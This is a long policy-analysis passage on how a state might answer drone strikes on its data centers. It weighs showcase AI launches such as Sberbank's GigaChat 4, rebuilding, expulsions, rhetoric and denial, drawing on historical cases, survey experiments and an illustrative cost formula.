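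The yearly conference would almost certainly have included a launch anyway. Sberbank has held it since 2019, according to RIA Novosti, and Putin attends every year, according to Kommersant's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026). The President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024) reports that staff showed him GigaChat products at the conference exhibition in December 2024. In 2025 he saw a line of GigaChat-based assistants, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia’s AI ambitions*, and TASS's *Putin delivering speech at international AI conference in Moscow* reports that Sberbank's first humanoid robot danced for him. Ifeng notes that the bank's flagship was already GigaChat 3.5 Ultra by August 2026, so a fourth generation that autumn was unsurprising.

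Neither Sberbank nor Putin presented GigaChat 4 as an answer to the attack, so it was not a showcase release. They may have had good reasons to avoid that claim. The bank had told its customers that the strike changed nothing, and boasting about surviving it would have reminded them that the drones got through. People in Balakovo might also have thought a new chatbot was a poor response to a neighbor's death.

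If the Kremlin had wanted to use the launch this way, the product would easily have met some of the conditions. It exists, and outsiders can test it because Sberbank published the model under the MIT license, which lets anyone download, change and sell it. Testing can also expose evasive answers. Niaka reports that GigaChat avoids giving specific examples of what Putin's opponents criticize and calls the subject "sensitive".

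Sberbank would find it harder to boast about the hardware. Its best-known supercomputers, Christofari and Christofari Neo, date from before the West greatly tightened its sanctions and rely on Nvidia chips, according to Ifeng. If the Balakovo site was still unfinished in October, Sberbank probably trained the model elsewhere, and the launch is weak evidence of how well its AI work could survive losing a working cluster. Other Russian institutions have turned to China. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* finds that even the most technically sophisticated private ones now build their AI on Chinese foundations. Releasing such a model could still show that an attack had failed, but it would be awkward to call the model sovereign.

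### The Huawei phone

China's reception of a new Huawei phone in 2023 shows how much appeal a release can have when people see it as an answer without being told. The United States had restricted sales to Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, in 2019. In 2020 it extended the rules to chips that foreign plants made with American technology, and TSMC stopped producing Huawei's most advanced processors. The restrictions were meant to cut off the company's chip supply, though they involved no physical attack.

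On 29 August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without a launch event and without saying who had made its processor. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department enforced US export restrictions, was visiting China at the time. Within days, the Canadian firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made the processor with a 7-nanometer process, which the restrictions were meant to prevent.

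The phone quickly sold out online. Chinese internet users shared mock advertisements showing Raimondo as Huawei's brand ambassador, and the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, wrote that the phone proved American suppression had failed. The enthusiasm lasted into 2024. In the first six weeks of that year, Huawei's phone sales in China were 64% higher than a year earlier and Apple's were 24% lower, according to the market research firm Counterpoint.

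Huawei did not say that it had timed the sale to coincide with Raimondo's visit, but the connection was obvious, and Chinese state media could explain it to anyone who had missed it. Customers could also hold the phone in their hands, which gave it a large advantage over a strike on a radar station in the desert. The phone did the United States little direct harm, but it embarrassed an American official, and that may have satisfied people who wanted the other side to suffer a little.

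Raimondo told a congressional committee that the timing of the phone's release had upset her, but that she had no evidence China could make chips like the phone's in large numbers. Republican lawmakers demanded an end to all technology exports to Huawei and SMIC. In October the Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chips and chipmaking machines, though officials had been working on that update before the phone appeared. Reuters later reported that the department had told American suppliers late that year to stop shipments to SMIC's most advanced plant. In May 2024 the department revoked licenses that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei.

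These restrictions were of the kind China already faced, so the dispute escalated but remained the same kind of dispute. A state that had bombed a chip plant could likewise respond to a new chip by bombing again. TechInsights' report identified the chip's manufacturer, and after a missile strike, an attacker would learn from a similar report which company to hit next.

### Enriched uranium after the sabotage at Natanz

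Iran gave a more alarming demonstration on 13 April 2021, two days after the second explosion at Natanz, when it told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to 60%. Power reactors normally use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and the 2015 nuclear agreement had limited Iran to 3.67%. Weapons usually need about 90%, but going from 60% to 90% takes comparatively little effort because most of the work is in the early stages of enrichment.

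President Hassan Rouhani said the decision was an answer to the attackers' malice. Within the week, Iran was enriching uranium toward 60% in a smaller pilot plant on the same site, and IAEA inspectors confirmed that it had begun. Unlike Sberbank's launch, this met every condition for a convincing release. The equipment had survived, the president had given the reason, and the inspectors, whom Iran's enemies trusted more than Iran itself, could check the result.

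The White House called the announcement provocative. Britain, France and Germany said Iran had no credible civilian need for uranium at that level. The talks on reviving the 2015 agreement that had begun the week before continued anyway, and Iran may have gained some bargaining power in them.

On 23 June a drone attacked a factory in Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iran again blamed Israel. That attack might have happened even without the announcement, since the sabotage had started earlier and enrichment at any level worried Israel. The longer-term harm is clearer, because Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium grew over the next four years, while a threatening speech would have lost its effect. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, cited Iran's enriched uranium when he announced that month's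 attack.

### Harmless displays and alarming ones

The sabotage at Natanz was meant to slow Iran's enrichment, and American export rules were meant to slow China's chipmaking. In each case, the reply demonstrated the ability that the other side had tried to prevent. A state that has been attacked should therefore consider what the attacker feared before choosing what to unveil. Almost any civilian product is safe to release if the attacker only wanted to punish, but if it was trying to stop progress in AI, as a rival following MAIM would be, even a good chatbot may convince it that the attack didn't do enough.

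GigaChat 4 probably gave Ukraine little new to fear. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) summarizes economist Aleksei Kiselev's argument that Russia and its technology sector are largely absent from the global conversation about AI. Ukraine has more reason to worry about Russian weapons. Kontur's *Russia's AI industry fuels the war* (2026), a Ukrainian study of 106 Russian AI companies, finds that developers use AI in drones mainly to navigate without GPS and to recognize people and vehicles. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian investigators concluded that no human had picked its final target, according to Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026). If Putin had answered the Balakovo strike by unveiling a better version of that drone, Ukraine would have had a stronger reason to look for the factory that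 makes it.

The ratings below assume that the attack happens in peacetime and that the government openly presents the product as its reply. They are judgments, because no attacked state has clearly tried any of these responses.

| Product | Domestic appeal | Escalation risk |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Medium, because people can try it at once but may prefer the one they already use | Low, unless the attacker wanted to stop AI progress in general |
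| Open-weight model | Low to medium, because developers notice it more than the public does | Low to medium, depending on what the model can do |
| Domestic chip | High if people can buy something that contains it | High if the attacker was targeting the chip supply, otherwise medium |
| Model with strong cyber or military abilities | Medium, because it sounds powerful but few people can see it work | High |

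Releasing a consumer chatbot in reply to an attack is risky because every answer requires computing power. If the attack has left the country short of computing power, the new service may be slow or crash on the first evening. A crash would help the attacker's reputation more than the government's. The developer can reduce the risk by admitting users gradually, though this makes the release less of a spectacle.

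The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Once thousands of people have copies, bombing another data center can't take the model away, which removes one motive for a second strike. The attacker can also download the model and see that it is less dangerous than feared. But the attacker is also free to use it, as GigaChat 4's MIT license allows a Ukrainian drone company to do. If a government later finds that the model can help with serious crimes, it can't withdraw the published weights.

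A domestic chip appeals to national pride and is easy to photograph, but a working sample doesn't show that a factory can produce it in quantity, as Raimondo pointed out. If the attacker hit a chip plant, it can infer from a new chip that another plant is still operating or that the old one has recovered, and then try to find out which. That risk may be reason enough for a state with only one or two advanced plants to choose a different display.

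Governments will probably be most tempted by a model with strong cyber or military abilities, since hawks at home can believe that it will hurt the attacker. But those abilities are hard to demonstrate. Using the model against a real network would be an attack, and publishing the flaws it has found would let the other side fix them. If the government keeps the details secret, the attacker has to guess what the model can do, and its generals will probably assume the worst. The attacker would also have a reason to act quickly, before the model is ready to be used against it.

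A chatbot is harder to distinguish from a cyber weapon than the table implies. A model that can write software and work unattended for hours may also be able to look for weaknesses in other people's software. An attacker might therefore see the programming scores and hundred-step tasks in a launch like Sberbank's as signs of hacking ability, even if a customer only wants help with a restaurant menu. A struck state that wants the release to look harmless could show features such as translation or medical advice, and let foreign researchers test the model for hacking abilities before the launch.

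### If the work was finished before the attack

A release doesn't necessarily show that a developer can still train models after a strike, because it may have trained the new model beforehand. This is probably true of GigaChat 4. Sberbank launched it six weeks after the strike, and developers usually need months to train and test a new generation of their largest model. The bank might have had something to present in November even if the attack had destroyed every chip it used for training.

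One of Huawei's laptops shows how old work can pass for new. The company began selling it in December 2023 with a 5-nanometer processor, more advanced than the one in the Mate 60 Pro, and observers wondered whether SMIC had advanced again. TechInsights took the laptop apart and found that TSMC had made the chip in Taiwan around 2020, before the American restrictions took full effect. Huawei had apparently stockpiled them.

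A release can still prove something about a country's present capacity. If millions of people use a chatbot on the evening of its launch, the country must have working computers and electricity, or access to them abroad, and its engineers must have kept copies of their work. But a release cannot easily show that the country can train the next model, which is what an attacker trying to stop AI progress would care about.

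Better evidence is possible but has weaknesses too. A model can normally answer questions only about events before the date when its developers stopped collecting text, so one that gives detailed answers about the weeks after the attack must have had some training since the attack. But the developers could add this information with a short extra round of training on far fewer chips, or let the model search the web. Inspectors using Shavit's method could check when and where a training run took place, but few governments would let them in just to settle an argument about a product launch.

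The objection that a model was trained before the attack matters less to a domestic audience than it seems to. Most people who try a chatbot will not ask when its training finished, and those who do may not mind the answer. If the attack was supposed to have crippled the country's technology, a working product contradicts that regardless of when engineers built it. A government can more easily defend openly saying that the model survived the attack than claiming to have built it afterward.

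Releasing a model trained before the attack proves little about what the state can still build, which may even be an advantage if the attacker fears new capabilities. The state can show its public that it is not beaten without suggesting that it has replaced the lost cluster. But the attacker might mistake the old model for a new one and bomb again to destroy a capability that no longer exists. To prevent this, the government could publish the date when training ended, though the release would then appeal less to nationalists at home.

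The attacked state can release a finished model as an answer only once. If its cluster is gone and it cannot get chips, it will not be able to train a successor, and its users will see foreign models improve while their own stays the same.

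## Answering with words alone

A government that has no new model to show can still respond with a speech, which requires no new act. It can deny the attack, play down the damage, threaten revenge later, or describe attacks it is already carrying out as the revenge.

Denial is better described as a substitute for symbolic retaliation than as a form of it, because a government that does not admit it was attacked has nothing to answer. Leaders will still weigh it alongside the other options. Only a state that is already fighting can relabel existing attacks as retaliation, and those attacks may do heavy damage. Russia tried some of each approach in October 2026.

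### What Russian officials said about the strikes

Russian officials and broadcasters had long played down drone attacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that attacks on Moscow had barely appeared on the news. Aleksandra Arkhipova, a social scientist in Paris, has collected the official euphemisms, which include "clap" for an explosion and "air target" for a drone. She thinks the authorities mainly want to keep pictures of frightened crowds off television.

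When drones hit Yandex's data center at Sasovo on 8 October, the Defense Ministry's summary listed the Ryazan region, where Sasovo lies, among five regions under attack but gave no details of any damage, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). Yandex told the business outlet RBC that a drone attack had started a fire. The news agency Interfax carried almost the same statement, but with the wording "an incident occurred". State-run RIA Novosti mentioned a fire but not the drones.

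In that summary, at least, the ministry omitted the strike rather than denying it. Omission is safer than lying because it leaves nothing to retract later. Other officials soon spoke more freely. In the table, the remarks by the Kremlin spokesman and Putin come from Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine* (2026), and the senator's come from an interview with Lenta.ru. The other two come from The Moscow Times' *Government Says It Helped Yandex Migrate Systems After Data Center Attacks* (2026) and *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026).

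| October 2026 | Speaker | Statement | Admits a hit on a data center? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Defense Ministry | Ukraine attacked five regions, including Ryazan | No |
| 8 | Senator Dmitry Perminov | Russian forces regularly answer such attacks | Yes |
| 13 | Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov | The government is discussing the attacks | Yes |
| 14 | Sberbank executive Alexander Vedyakhin | Drones targeted the bank's unfinished data center | Yes |
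| 14 | Digital minister Maksut Shadayev | The ministry found Yandex other sites for its key systems | By implication |
| 14 | Putin, opening a cybersecurity meeting | Russia faces "direct and hybrid aggression from abroad" | No |
| 15 | Putin, at a business congress | "They started it" | Unclear |

### "They started it"

On 15 October Putin spoke by video link to Business Russia, an association of companies. Tatyana Kim, founder of the online marketplace Wildberries, raised the Ukrainian attacks on her company's warehouses. Putin replied that Russia had not expected such strikes, that Ukraine had made the first move, and that Russia had begun to respond. He said the Ukrainians were now "squealing" about energy facilities and other sites, including data centers. He called Ukraine's latest strikes on Russian refineries insignificant.

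Journalists interpret Putin's remarks differently. The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) describes them as his first public acknowledgment of the attacks on Yandex and Sberbank, and says they contradict the Defense Ministry. Meduza thinks the context leaves it unclear whether he meant those attacks or Russia's own strikes on Ukrainian data centers. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, interprets the remarks as a threat of more strikes on Ukraine's energy system and data centers.

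Meduza's caution seems right. People usually complain about damage to their own side, so the data centers that the Ukrainians were "squealing" about were probably Ukrainian. If so, Putin was boasting about Russia's own strikes and never said that anyone had hit Yandex. His remarks would still conflict with the ministry's reason for striking Ukrainian data centers. The ministry had cited the work those sites did for Ukraine's forces, whereas Putin described the strikes as payback. State media later returned to the military explanation, as Sputnik did in its count of the October strikes.

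Putin's claim that "They started it" is false for both data centers and energy. Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers since September. It began its mass attacks on Ukraine's power grid in October 2022, more than a year before Ukraine's sustained campaign against Russian refineries. Putin's account sounds plausible only because it treats attacks on warehouses, refineries and data centers as a single dispute.

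Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the government's newspaper, quoted "They started it" in a report about warehouses and energy that did not mention data centers. The article also reminded readers that the government had let marketplace sellers with heavy losses postpone their taxes. Those sellers already knew their stock had burned, so there was no point in hiding it from them.

Perminov had answered in a similar way a week before Putin, within hours of the Sasovo fire. He said Russian troops were already responding by striking Ukraine's bridges, supply lines and arms industry, and would continue. On 10 October Russia hit two more Ukrainian data centers, one in Odesa and one in Kyiv, but it might well have done so anyway.

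A government that calls its current campaign revenge can announce the retaliation immediately and does not have to choose a target. But Russia's strikes had been going on for weeks when the drones reached Sasovo, so a skeptical listener could ask why the strikes had not prevented the attack. The label also gives the other side no reason to stop, since the bombing will continue whatever it does. Ukraine struck VK's data center three days after Putin's speech.

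### Syria's silence in 2007

Israeli jets bombed Syria's suspected reactor in the early hours of 6 September 2007. Syria had no existing campaign to relabel as retaliation. That afternoon its state news agency said that air defenses had driven off Israeli planes, and that the planes had dropped munitions on empty land without causing harm. Israel said nothing, and its military censor stopped Israeli journalists from reporting the raid on their own authority.

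Israel deliberately kept quiet about the strike. George W. Bush, the US president at the time, writes in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted total secrecy to avoid forcing President Bashar al-Assad to retaliate. The silence let Assad give his own account, and on 1 October he told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building. He said Syria had a right to retaliate, but that this did not have to mean a bomb for a bomb. Syria never retaliated openly, and in May 2008 the two governments announced that they were holding indirect peace talks through Turkey.

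In April 2008, more than seven months after the raid and before those talks became public, American officials released photographs from inside the building. They said they had waited partly because early publicity might have pushed Syria into retaliating. Syria dismissed the evidence as a fabrication. Israel did not formally admit the raid until March 2018.

Assad had more reason to keep quiet than most leaders would. He could not complain about losing a reactor without admitting that he had hidden it from international inspectors, and Israel's air force was far stronger than his. Israel's silence therefore doesn't fully explain his restraint, though it did spare him a public humiliation. A state that sabotages a secret AI project and the state that loses it might also both find silence convenient. Ukraine did not want to keep quiet in 2026, and Zelensky announced that it had hit back on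 the day of the first strike.

Denial can work even if the attacker boasts of the attack. On 29 September 2016, India announced that its soldiers had crossed the line dividing Kashmir and struck militants on the Pakistani side. Pakistan said the Indians had only fired across the line, killing two Pakistani soldiers, so it had no raid to avenge. Its army took reporters to the area to support its account, and few independent witnesses could get there to check.

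Pakistan also played down the damage in February 2019, when Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, much deeper inside the country. It said the bombs had landed on an empty hillside, and commercial satellite images later showed the buildings still standing. Pakistan nevertheless sent its own aircraft to bomb the Indian side the next day. Foreign jets had openly entered its airspace, which was embarrassing even though they did little damage.

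### Fires that anyone can see

In 2007, about seven weeks passed before outside analysts published commercial satellite images of the Syrian site. At Sasovo, outside evidence appeared in less than a day. NASA's free fire-monitoring maps showed a blaze at Yandex's location shortly after 2 a.m., and The Insider published the match that afternoon with a picture of the smoke. Moscow can censor Russian map companies but not NASA or foreign satellite firms. The Insider had reported in 2025 that a court ordered Yandex to hide maps and photographs of an oil refinery because of drone attacks.

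A government that has lost a data center will find the outages harder to hide than the damage visible in satellite images, because customers notice when a payment fails. According to Meduza, users reported trouble with the classified-ads site Avito, the mobile operator MegaFon, Russian Railways and T-Bank after the Sasovo strike.

A government can sometimes lie about the cause of an outage, because the outage itself does not reveal it. But the government needs the company's help, and the company has to explain the failure to its customers. It would usually rather blame a drone than its own engineers. Amazon first attributed its outage to unexplained "objects", but abandoned that account after about a day.

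Claims that an attack did little damage are more believable when backups work. Sberbank and VK could say that their services were running normally, and many of their users had no way to disprove it. Shadayev's ministry found Yandex other sites for its key systems, which may have shortened the period in which the public could see the damage. Official statements do not help customers whose files have disappeared.

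Silence can also leave people imagining deaths that never happened, as Shandler and colleagues' control group did, and demanding revenge for them.

### When the attacker denies it

Israel's silence helped Syria because it left some doubt about what had happened. The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* gives the results of three survey experiments on this effect. The study is about why hostile acts often don't lead to escalation when the state behind them issues a denial that hardly anyone believes. The survey firm Lucid supplied the participants, and about half of each sample read a version of the story with a denial. Participants rated their support for condemnation, sanctions, an airstrike and war, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a scale from 0 to 100.

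| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 954 | 477 | 492 |
| Average support for escalation | 55 | 53 | 66 |
| Change when the state denied the act | −13.7 | −20.4 | −3.0 |

The first two effects are large. The third is so small that it could be due to chance, and it is no longer even weakly statistically significant when the researchers give war and airstrikes more weight than condemnation.

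The researchers also measured how certain participants were about who was responsible, how insulted they felt, and how much they worried about reputation. In the first two experiments, a denial lowered all three. Lower certainty explained the largest share of the effect, 46% in the first experiment and 62% in the second. Those shares fall to 21% and 46% under a stricter method that allows the three reactions to influence one another.

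Certainty may also explain the weak third result. Participants in that experiment were more certain from the start about who was responsible, and the denial reduced their certainty less. So a denial can calm people even if nobody fully believes it, but probably only if it leaves them some doubt about who did it.

Hawks wanted more escalation than other participants in every experiment, but the denial reduced their support for it by about as much as anyone else's. In the third experiment, the denial did not reduce support among the strongest nationalists, those who felt most strongly that their country was superior.

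These experiments test the effect of a denial by the attacker. The struck state cannot issue that denial, but it can leave room for one by not publishing proof of who was responsible. That may help after covert sabotage of chips or a training run. After a missile strike, an attacker's denial will probably make as little difference as it did in the third experiment.

### Threats of revenge later

The best evidence on tough talk without action comes from two survey experiments in China, which Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). One described an invented crisis, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events in China's territorial and maritime disputes. The researchers varied the government statements they presented and measured how far respondents approved of the government's performance.

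Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had first explicitly threatened to use force. Vague threats raised approval, even though the government did not act on them. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by promising future success or reminded people of past injustices by foreign powers.

Americans punish explicit bluffs too. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz asked 1,127 American adults about a president facing one country's invasion of another. Disapproval was about 16 points higher when the president threatened to push the invader back and then did nothing than when he stayed out from the start.

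These results suggest that a leader who does not intend to strike is better off making a threat that names no date, target or weapon. It is much harder to check whether a leader has kept a vow that "this crime will not go unpunished" than a promise to destroy the attacker's largest data center. However, no participants in either experiment came from a country that had just lost a data center. The Chinese government can also silence critics who would point out that its threat was empty, whereas the opposition in a democracy can keep asking when the punishment will begin.

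Vague threats also lose credibility when a state keeps making them and rarely acts. Over the following decade Israel bombed Syria many more times, and the Syrian government often said it would respond "at the appropriate time and place". It responded so rarely that the phrase became a joke among its critics.

A leader may also end up carrying out a threat that was meant to buy time. After the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh died in an attack in Tehran on 31 July 2024, Iran's supreme leader called revenge a duty. Iran did nothing for two months, then on 1 October fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel and named Haniyeh among the dead it was avenging. By then Israel had also killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Iran's most important ally, the Lebanese group Hezbollah, so Iran might have fired even without the promise. Still, hard-liners had been able to cite the promise throughout those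 two months. Israel answered with the strikes that destroyed Iran's radars.

### Cheap words and their risks

Words are the easiest reply for an attacked state to make and give the attacker the least to avenge, but they also do the least for people at home. A threat publicly names the attacker and refers to the attack, but it only promises future harm. A denial does none of this, so it works only if people do not notice that anything needs answering. That was possible when the target was a building in the Syrian desert, but it is very unlikely when the target is a company whose maps and taxis millions of people use.

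A leader who speaks too soon also has fewer options later. After calling the damage trivial, a leader will find it hard to justify a strike a week later, when engineers report serious losses. Giving a vague warning first and acting on it later is easier than taking back a claim that the damage was minor.

Playing down the damage is especially dangerous if the attacker wanted to deny the state a capability. A government that insists its best computers survived gives the attacker a reason to strike again. Yandex avoided this mistake when it declined to tell Reuters whether the drones had damaged the supercomputers at Sasovo. A government can do the same by announcing when maps and payments will work again and saying nothing about the AI chips.

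## Choosing among the options

A limited strike satisfies the domestic public most but is the hardest option to reverse. Public statements are quick and safe but satisfy few people. The ratings below assume that the attack happened in peacetime and killed nobody, and that the attacked state knows who did it.

| Reply | Domestic appeal | Escalation risk | Speed | Reversibility | Dependence on luck |
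|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on a low-value target abroad | High: people see the attacker hit | High: someone may die | Days: planners need a target and a warning | None: a missile can't be recalled | High: one stray missile changes everything |
| Announced rebuilding | Medium to high: services come back | Medium, but high if the attacker wanted to stop a capability | Hours to announce, years to finish | Medium: plans can shrink, with embarrassment | Medium: needs chips and willing suppliers |
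| Expelling diplomats | Medium: names the attacker but hurts it little | Low: the usual answer is more expulsions | Same day | High: ambassadors can return | Low: nobody is in danger |
| Showcase release | Medium: people can try the product | Low to high, depending on what it can do | Weeks or months, unless something is ready | Low: published weights stay public | Medium: the product may flop or crash |
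| Words alone | Low: nothing happens to the attacker | Low: it has nothing to avenge | Hours | Medium: a vague warning can lapse, a denial is harder to retract | Low to medium: new evidence may contradict them |

Reversibility matters most in the first days, because early reports of an attack are often wrong. Amazon spoke of "objects" before it mentioned drones, and the count of American injuries at Al Asad rose from none to 110 in about a month. A government that expels an attaché and then learns it misjudged the attack can readmit the attaché.

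How much a reply depends on luck is separate from its escalation risk. Two replies might be equally likely to provoke another strike, but if the outcome of one depends on whether a guard went home on time, the government can do nothing about it after launch.

### An invented case

Imagine a country at peace with its neighbors. One night a rival's drones burn down a data center outside the capital. Nobody dies, the wreckage identifies the sender, and card payments fail for three days. The government can compare its replies with a simple sum:

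Cost of a reply = D + p × L

D is the penalty at home for a reply that people find too weak, p is the chance that the attacker strikes again after the reply, and L is the loss from that new strike. D and L must be in the same units, so a new strike with L = 10 hurts the government as much as the anger it would face for answering with words alone (D = 10).

The numbers are illustrative. No survey or crisis has measured them, and their order is a judgment from the cases and experiments.

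| Reply | D | p | Cost at L = 10 | Cost at L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 10 | 0.05 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Expulsions | 7 | 0.07 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| Showcase release | 6 | 0.10 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Announced rebuilding | 5 | 0.15 | 6.5 | 11.0 |
| Limited strike | 2 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 12.0 |

A loss of 10 might represent another ordinary data center whose customers keep copies of their data elsewhere. The limited strike is then the best option, because the government could withstand another attack. A loss of 40 might represent the country's only cluster able to train a large model. In that case, expulsions are the best option, and the limited strike is as bad as an empty televised statement.

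The strike and the expulsions have equal totals when 2 + 0.25L = 7 + 0.07L, which gives an L of about 28. A release has a slightly lower total than either when L is between about 27 and 33, but the difference is less than a fifth of a point, too small to matter when the numbers are invented. Words have the lowest total only when L is above 150.

These figures assume the attacker mainly wanted to punish. If it wanted to stop a capability, rebuilding becomes far riskier. Raising the p for rebuilding from 0.15 to 0.40 raises its cost at L = 40 from 11 to 21, which turns a respectable option into the worst one by a wide margin. A release that displays the feared ability also becomes riskier, and doubling its p to 0.20 raises its cost from 10 to 14. The figure for expulsions should change less, because expelling an attaché reveals nothing about what the engineers can still build.

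### What the sum leaves out

If the attacker will strike again regardless of the reply, p is the same for every option and only D matters. The limited strike then beats the other options at any value of L, though a harsher reply might beat it. This helps explain why Ukraine, already under constant bombardment, had so little use for symbolic gestures in October 2026.

The leader who chooses the reply also bears the public's anger personally but shares the harm from the next strike with everyone else. Suppose the true loss, L, is 40 but the leader counts only half of it. The leader then puts the total harm at 7 for the limited strike and 8.4 for expulsions, and so prefers the strike. When the full loss is counted, the totals are 12 and 9.8, so expulsions are better for the country. A cabinet that wants an honest comparison should ask somebody who isn't running for office to estimate L.

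The sum also counts only one more strike. A second attack would anger the public again and lead to a second reply, probably a harsher one. L should therefore include the likely losses from whatever follows, which makes it larger and much harder to estimate.

### The argument for a symbolic reply

The case for symbolic retaliation rests on four premises:

1. After such an attack, the public wants a visible answer more than it wants equal damage.
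2. A symbolic act can supply that answer.
3. The attacker will read the act as final.
4. The country can bear the loss of what the attack destroyed.

If all four conditions hold, a symbolic reply is better than retaliating in kind, which is riskier, or staying silent, which leaves the public unsatisfied.

The claim about what the public wants is plausible when an attack destroys machines but kills no one. In the survey experiments, people wanted some reply even when the damage was small, and heavier damage mostly made them want a harsher one. But no experiment has asked people to choose between a symbolic reply and one that does equal damage, and a government with a thin majority may depend on hawks who want more than a symbolic reply.

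There is stronger evidence that symbolic retaliation satisfies the public when it involves bombing than when it is milder, but bombing is also more likely to kill someone. Pakistan's armed forces gained support at home after bombing militants in Iran, whereas Prague's first expulsions in 2021 were soon followed by demands for more. Huawei's phone delighted people in China without hurting anyone, but it was not a response to the bombing of a Chinese factory.

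The premise about the attacker is the weakest. A rival that wanted to stop an AI project may bomb the new building even if it accepts that no more missiles are coming. So the argument works only if an attacker that expects no more retaliation has no other reason to strike.

That assumption is especially doubtful in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that stability depends less on how close a country is to AGI than on what its rivals' leaders believe. In the same volume, Sarah Kreps thinks the main source of danger is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, because states can misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. So even if a government sends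 a clear message about its missiles, its rival may still worry about its computers.

The choice depends partly on whether the country can bear the loss. It usually can if the attack took down banking apps and maps, once engineers have restored them from copies. Whether it can bear the loss of a frontier AI cluster depends on how its leaders see the AI race. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. Both sides kept making progress more slowly, and sabotage had not stopped AI development in any game the writer had seen. If real sabotage works like that, the victim has lost time, which is easier to forgive than the loss of lives. The essay acknowledges that the games are a small sample. And a leader who thinks that whoever finishes first will dominate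 the world may find a year's delay unbearable.

The argument therefore works well for a fairly narrow kind of attack, one that killed nobody, destroyed something replaceable, and came from a state that wanted to punish or frighten. For other attacks, at least one premise holds only if the attacked state adds something to the gesture, such as air defenses or an agreement on what the new site will run.

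### "It teaches them that such strikes are cheap"

People who want a harder reply can argue that a few drones can wreck a building worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that if the victim only expels five attachés in response, any government with a grievance will see that such an attack is worthwhile. Each attack will look too small to fight over, so the victim will never fight, and after ten attacks it will have lost an industry. On this view, only a reply that hurts the attacker more than the attack helped it can break the pattern.

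Several writers make parts of this case. The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026) treats the strikes on Amazon's sites as showing how cheaply an attacker can disrupt systems that depend on AI. An article republished by Georgia Tech suggests that the sites may have been targets of convenience, "hit because they could be hit", and predicts more such attacks in future wars. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that gray-zone attacks, meaning hostile acts kept below the level of open war, exploit the victim's uncertainty about how much it cares about each thing it loses, while the small effects add up.

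In the invented case, this objection is that p is too low for the mild replies. At L = 40, expulsions lose their whole advantage over the limited strike if the lesson attackers draw from them raises the chance of a new attack from 7% to 12.5%. No intelligence service can estimate such a chance to within five percentage points, so a government can't use the table to refute the objection.

But the objection also assumes that a harder reply would better deter future attacks, and there is little evidence for that. Ukraine's reply in kind did not stop Russia's strikes. Mueller lists three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: protecting the target so that an attack will probably fail, threatening to punish the attacker, and offering the attacker something for holding back. A symbolic reply weakens the threat of punishment a little but does not affect the other two. Dispersed servers and copies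 abroad make the next strike less rewarding, even if it remains cheap to carry out.

Some attacks may fail even if the victim doesn't retaliate. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran wanted to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans and failed. If he is right, Iran learned that burning data centers achieves little. But he wrote in May, and by October the Stargate campus was reportedly under review.

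The objection is strongest when the attacker wants to be feared. RUSI sees the data center strikes as part of an Iranian effort to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies, running down their air defense stocks and imposing economic costs. A mild reply gives such an attacker the reputation it wanted. The state may well stop for now, but use the same weapon again in the next crisis. A government facing this kind of attacker could reply mildly to the current attack, but would have to spend heavily to make the next one fail.

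### "Any reply is a needless risk"

The opposite camp thinks even a symbolic response is too much. Expulsions and speeches won't restore the destroyed building, and every public reply makes the attacker's leaders think about how they look to their own people. This camp worries less about anger at home, which fades, than about a second strike, whose damage might take years to repair. It therefore wants the government to buy generators and air defenses, copy its data abroad, and have its foreign ministry say as little as possible.

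Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a related view of the whole AI race in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and focus on avoiding strategic disaster, however the race goes. A country that could withstand an attack would have less need to respond to it, though Frelinger and Mueller don't conclude that a state should ignore one.

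Silence can be the best option. If its p is 0.04, slightly below that of words, its total at L = 40 is D + 1.6, which is lower than the total for expulsions as long as D is below 8.2. Syria kept D that low in 2007 because its people had never heard of the reactor it lost. A government whose citizens could not pay for groceries for three days will not be able to, because its penalty for saying nothing would probably exceed the 10 points for words alone.

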